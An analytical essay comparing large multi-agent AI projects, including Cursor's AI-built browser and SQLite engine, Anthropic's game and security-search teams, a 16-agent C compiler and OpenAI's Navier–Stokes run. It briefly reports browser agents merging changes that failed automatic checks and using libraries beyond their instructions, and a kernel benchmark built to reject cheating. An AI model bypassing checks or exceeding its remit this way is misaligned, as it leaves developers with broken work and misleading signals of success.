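Cursor also removed the integrator, an agent whose checking and merging had become a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. Lin wrote in January that workers could already handle conflicts themselves, but by July he had changed his mind, reporting that they tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. Cursor's later system therefore uses a neutral agent to resolve merge conflicts. Unlike the integrator, this agent acts only when two changes conflict.

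Cursor also began letting agents save code with small errors, relying on other agents to fix them soon after. When it had required every commit (a saved set of changes) to be fully correct, a single typo could stop the whole team. Many agents rushed to fix the same mistake and got in each other's way. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and steady after the change, though he gives no figure. He recommends that an agent regularly take a snapshot of the code and repair it before release.

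The team peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour and made 10 million tool calls in a week. In Willison's interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Lin puts the peak at about 2,000 agents, with roughly 300 on each large machine. The planners inherited the first and broadest split from Cursor's staff, who had divided the browser into streams of work, each with its own team. During the interview, the team for CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, had nine planners and 111 tasks in progress after 46 hours.

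### How good the browser was

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the browser "kind of works", as Goldman reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* (2026). Two days after Cursor's first post, the blogger embedding-shapes found that the browser didn't compile. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) reports 34 errors and no cleanly compiling version among the last 100 commits. The agents had also merged changes that failed the automatic checks.

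A steady error rate can produce this result. If a large team adds new mistakes as fast as it repairs old ones, the number of faults stays constant, but the program may never work. Repairing the code before release is then essential, and Cursor seems to have published its code without doing so.

Cursor soon added build instructions and fixed the problem. In his own *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Willison describes building the browser and opening Google's home page and his blog. Both looked mostly right, with glitches such as a huge plus sign near the search button. JavaScript, which most interactive sites need, was off. Lin explained in the interview that an agent had disabled it because the team was still writing the JavaScript engine. Another agent had brought in an existing engine rather than wait.

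FastRender's code was less impressive than its screenshots. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rates it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems the firm has measured. The firm estimates that changing this code takes about four times as long as changing a good codebase. The architecture scored 2.1, mainly because the components were entangled. The firm sells such analyses, so it has an interest in finding problems, but it used the same scale as for its clients' code.

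Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, agreed that Cursor's browser was a fair demonstration but not a good browser engine. In The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, he compares it with Ladybird and Servo, two browser projects that do much more with about a million lines each. Cursor's code had well over a million lines, and Software Improvement Group counted more than three million.

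Lin attributes part of the trouble to his own instructions. He had asked the agents to implement the web's specifications, so they spent time on obscure features. He hadn't said which outside libraries they could use, so they used some for parts he wanted them to write themselves. The instructions for a later run banned specific libraries, and the code was divided into many self-contained packages. These changes corrected the library problem and made the work several times as fast, partly because the agents spent less time waiting for code to compile. A planner can split a project only as well as its instructions allow, and restructuring the code seems to have helped here as much as any change to the team.

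The browser may also not have needed thousands of agents. After criticising Cursor, embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single Codex agent, which wrote a basic browser in 20,000 lines. Willison found in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026) that it displayed his blog well, apart from a missing image. Displaying a few pages is therefore weak evidence that a large team was needed. The comparison still isn't a fair test of one agent against a team, because a skilled programmer guided the single agent throughout and the two browsers had different goals.

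### What Cursor changed in its planner-led teams

Cursor's SQLite experiment, which also compared expensive planners with cheap workers, allows a better comparison because the old and new versions of the team had the same models and the same amount of time. Planners led both versions. With Grok 4.5, the old team's commits reached 68,000 within two hours, roughly 70 times the new team's number. The old team also produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it, while the new team had fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

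Planners in the old team duplicated each other's work, and the code ended up with three separate packages for SQL, the database query language. One file had 7,771 conflicts and had been edited by 1,173 agents. In the new team, planners must make the design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the tree decide the same question. They record their decisions in shared documents, and any code that relies on a decision must cite its document. If a file grows too large, the software also blocks changes to it until an outside agent has split it.

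With Fable 5 planning and Composer 2.5 carrying out the work, both teams eventually passed the whole test, but the old team's engine had 64,305 lines of code and the new team's had 9,908. The test score alone would not have shown this difference. Lin changed many things at once, so the experiment can't show which rule helped most, but it does show that two planner-led teams can differ greatly.

Planning was easier in Cursor's *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, by Lin, Modi and colleagues. The agents had to speed up 235 kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. Each kernel was a separate problem, and a benchmark could time every attempt and reject cheating. A single planner moved workers between kernels according to the results. After three weeks, the agents had beaten the existing version of 149 kernels, and the average speed-up was 38%.

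A single agent had optimised those existing versions, so this is the closest thing to a control in Cursor's large projects. However, the single agent worked in PyTorch, a high-level toolkit, while the team wrote lower-level code that allows finer control of the processor. Lin and colleagues also don't report giving both the same computing budget. The extra speed may be due as much to the language and the three weeks of trials as to the team.

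### Anthropic's game studios

Anthropic's fantasy-game experiment compared ways of organising a large team more directly. Each group of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours and one of three prompts:

- The baseline told the agents to form teams and work together.
- Another prescribed the types of team, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing.
- The last named one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

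The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad. They didn't run at a speed people could follow, their interfaces were baffling, and they were very hard to learn. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste and says the models still need a lot of human direction for this kind of work.

If every game is bad, though, the experiment is unlikely to show that one form of organisation produces better games. The two other measures, the proportion of proposed changes that agents merged and the amount of code they shared, could still have revealed a difference. Anthropic's published charts average both measures over the three prompts, so readers can't see how small the differences were.

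The model mattered much more. Newer models merged far more of their changes, but all except Sonnet 5 did so largely by keeping to their own files. Anthropic measured sharing by how much of an agent's files other agents had written, giving more weight to files in which the agent itself had written a larger share. For example, an agent that wrote 80% of one file and 20% of another would score

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

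An agent that works only on its own files scores 0.

Neither measure shows whether the agents should have shared more. A good planner tries to give workers separate files, so a low score can mean that it divided the work well. But in a game, combat, inventory and the map affect each other, so agents that never touch each other's code may leave those connections unfinished.

### A search that agents organised themselves

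Searching for security flaws suits a self-organised team better, because one agent's missed bug doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to examine. The agents chose where to look, built tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent then decided which findings were new and valid.

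For comparison, Anthropic also ran independent agents, each with an assigned section of the projects' core code. Neither group had a planner. The figures are for Mythos Preview:

| Search | Flaws found | Tokens | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-organising team, all findings | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Self-organising team, assigned areas only | about 133 | 27 million | about 4.9 |
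| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

The self-organising team found about three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but roughly half of its flaws lay outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Excluding those, it found about 1.5 times as many per token. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this measure. The independent agents found only 21 flaws, so given chance variation, their true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 5 per million tokens.

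That comparison is a little unfair to the self-organising team because it excludes findings from outside the core directories but still counts the tokens the agents spent on them. If the agents spent half their tokens outside the core directories, the rate inside them would also be about 9.9. Anthropic doesn't report how the tokens were split, so the true rate could be well above 4.9.

Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary. But the independent agents added only nine flaws to the team's list, or about 1.4 per million tokens, while the team found 254 that they missed. The team was still finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate, so it might have found more than 60 others with the 6.5 million tokens the independent agents used.

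Much of the team's advantage seems to come from the freedom to search elsewhere. Independent agents might also have gained from that freedom without a forum, although several would probably have searched the same places. A planner could also have sent agents outside the core code and changed their assignments as findings arrived, as Cursor's planner did with the kernels. Anthropic tested neither arrangement. The model again made a large difference, since a self-organising team of Opus 4.8 agents found 41 flaws.

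### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Carlini's C compiler is the clearest success for a team without a planner. Each of its 16 agents worked on its own copy of the code and claimed tasks through text files in a shared folder. If two agents chose the same task, Git rejected the second claim and that agent had to pick another. When an agent finished a task, it merged the others' changes into its own, uploaded the result and removed its claim. The software then started a new session, and the agent chose another task.

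Cursor's equal-status agents also claimed tasks and used locks, so a different kind of lock may explain some of the difference. Carlini's agents locked one task at a time, so no agent had to wait for a task another was doing. Git also enforced the claims, which gave agents fewer chances to make mistakes.

Carlini reports that his agents usually took the "next most obvious" problem. This resembles how Cursor's agents chose small, safe changes, but it did little harm here because the compiler's large test suites produced hundreds of separate failures, each a small task with a clear finish. The agents could build most of a compiler by fixing one failing test after another. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on compiling a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis.

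This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Compiling it was one giant task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Having more agents didn't help because there was only one visible problem to work on.

Carlini solved this with a new test that used GCC, an established compiler that could already build the kernel correctly. The test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault lay in other files. If it failed, the agent could move more files to GCC until it had narrowed down the cause. Agents therefore got different files and different bugs, and could work in parallel again. Some pairs of files failed only in combination, and finding these took a further search.

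A planner might have found such a split, but telling it to assign work wouldn't have been enough, because someone had to notice that a trusted compiler could turn one failure into many separate ones. In this project a person noticed, so the team had help with planning even without a planning agent. Carlini also gave some agents standing roles, such as removing duplicate code, improving speed or writing documentation.

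He spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks. The finished compiler still relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the code it produced ran slower than GCC's even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Willison notes in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, compared it to a "competent textbook implementation".

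The project had no control, so we don't know whether a single agent with the same \$20,000 would have done as well given more time, or failed. Carlini had given the same job to earlier models, and Opus 4.5 could pass large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. The improvement with Opus 4.6 suggests that the model mattered at least as much as the team. UT Austin's slides conclude that the project proves a capability but doesn't show that 16 agents should be the usual team for programming.

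### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The largest of these teams, about 10,000 OpenAI agents, worked on a mathematical question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It was not known whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, the agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They took about 88 hours, and a separate model took another 17 hours to verify the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

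According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), people made several decisions that a planner might otherwise make:

- They chose the problems, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems.
- They gave different groups different versions of the question. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others that they can break down.
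- They encouraged the groups to try a variety of approaches.
- When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours, they moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution.
- They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and put these into new prompts. The successful group received such guidance.

The agents found the mathematical argument, ran code, read sources from a stored copy of the internet and exchanged messages within their groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's \$1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits the strategy behind the proof to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The two had built flows with infinite speeds by combining an endless series of layers, but the outside force in their construction wasn't smooth enough for the prize problem.

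OpenAI didn't disclose in its account whether planners led the agents within the group. The agents may have been equals, had a tree of planners like Cursor's, or chosen leaders themselves. This proof therefore shouldn't be counted as a success for either form of team.

According to the published totals, work on Navier–Stokes involved 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output, or some 48,000 tokens per message. If 10,000 agents had sent all the messages, each would have sent 270, or about three an hour. Ten thousand agents also form almost 50 million pairs, so direct messages could have connected only a small share of them. Most of the effort evidently went into separate work, but that could be true of either a planner-led team or a loose team of equals that posts to a shared board.

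The run's computing also cost several million dollars, according to OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, as reported by Quanta Magazine. Willison calculates that all 300 billion output tokens, including those for other problems, would cost \$15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes work alone would cost about \$6.5 million at that price. OpenAI doesn't say how the other groups, which varied in size, performed. Their results might have shown whether the problem needed so many agents.

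### Why the lessons conflict

| Project | How far the pieces depended on each other | Who divided the work | How the team or its developers checked results | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | Heavily, through shared code | People chose the streams; planners divided each one | Compiler, web specifications and screenshots | Earlier designs, with other prompts and some other models |
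| Cursor's SQLite | Heavily at first, less once the design was fixed | Planners | Millions of queries with known answers, hidden from the agents | Old and new planner-led teams |
| Cursor's kernels | Hardly at all | People supplied 235 problems; a planner assigned workers | Automatic timing and correctness checks | Single-agent versions in another language |
| Anthropic's games | Heavily | The agents, or one acting as chief executive | No clear test of a good game | Prompts, models and team sizes |
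| Anthropic's security search | Hardly at all | The agents themselves | Reviews by other agents and a final arbiter | Independent agents with assigned areas |
| C compiler | Little, until the Linux kernel | Agents picked failing tests; Carlini redesigned the kernel test | Test suites and comparison with GCC | None for the team |
| Navier–Stokes proof | Heavily within one proof, little between approaches | People divided the versions; unknown within groups | Lean | None for the team |

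None of these projects compared the quality of the finished products of a planner-led team and a team of equals that had the same model, tools and budget. Anthropic's games came closest, but they were too poor to reveal much. Cursor tried equals first and planners later, while also improving its prompts and software, and it didn't report retesting the equals with those improvements. Some of what it attributes to planners could therefore be due to the other changes.

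The opposite verdicts on leadership may reflect differences in what the leaders could do. Anthropic's chief executive agent got its role only from a prompt. The other agents kept their access to the forum and the repository, and a single leader might have had 79 agents to direct. In Cursor's final team, the software separated the roles: planners wrote no code, workers couldn't talk to each other, and sub-planners shared the planning. Cursor's experience with a single overloaded executor suggests that appointing a chief executive for 80 agents wouldn't help much. An experiment could test this explanation by using the same agents and task and varying only whether the software enforces the roles.

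Dependence between the pieces explains another part of the conflict. Agents working as equals did well when each could take a different failing test or search a different piece of code, and badly when they all faced the same kernel bug. But dependence can't explain everything, because a planner doesn't remove the connections between pieces, and several planners can overlook them just as workers do. Cursor's planners collided thousands of times on SQLite until they had to settle shared decisions before delegating.

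Good tests may have mattered more than whether a planner led the team. Carlini used 16 copies of Opus 4.6, without a planner, to build a compiler that could compile Linux. When Anthropic had large groups of the same model build games, the agents merged few of the changes they proposed. The teams also differed in size, time and tools, so tests aren't the only possible cause. But the compiler agents could see exactly which program failed and whether a change had fixed it, while the game agents had no comparable way to tell whether they were making progress.

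Newer models may also need less direction. Cursor's team of equals used models from late 2025, and in Anthropic's experiment the model generation changed how agents merged and shared code far more than the prompts did. Because Sonnet 5 can work on shared files, Cursor's early failure is a poor guide to what a team of equals could do now. The same ability could equally improve planner-led teams, so the gap between the two might have stayed the same.

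The teams that seem to have organised themselves often had their work divided for them by someone outside the team. Carlini's tests supplied hundreds of separate tasks, and he made new ones when they ran out. OpenAI's staff divided the versions of the problem and carried ideas between groups. Only the security search left nearly all the choices to the agents, and it was also the project where one agent's poor choice did the least harm to the others.
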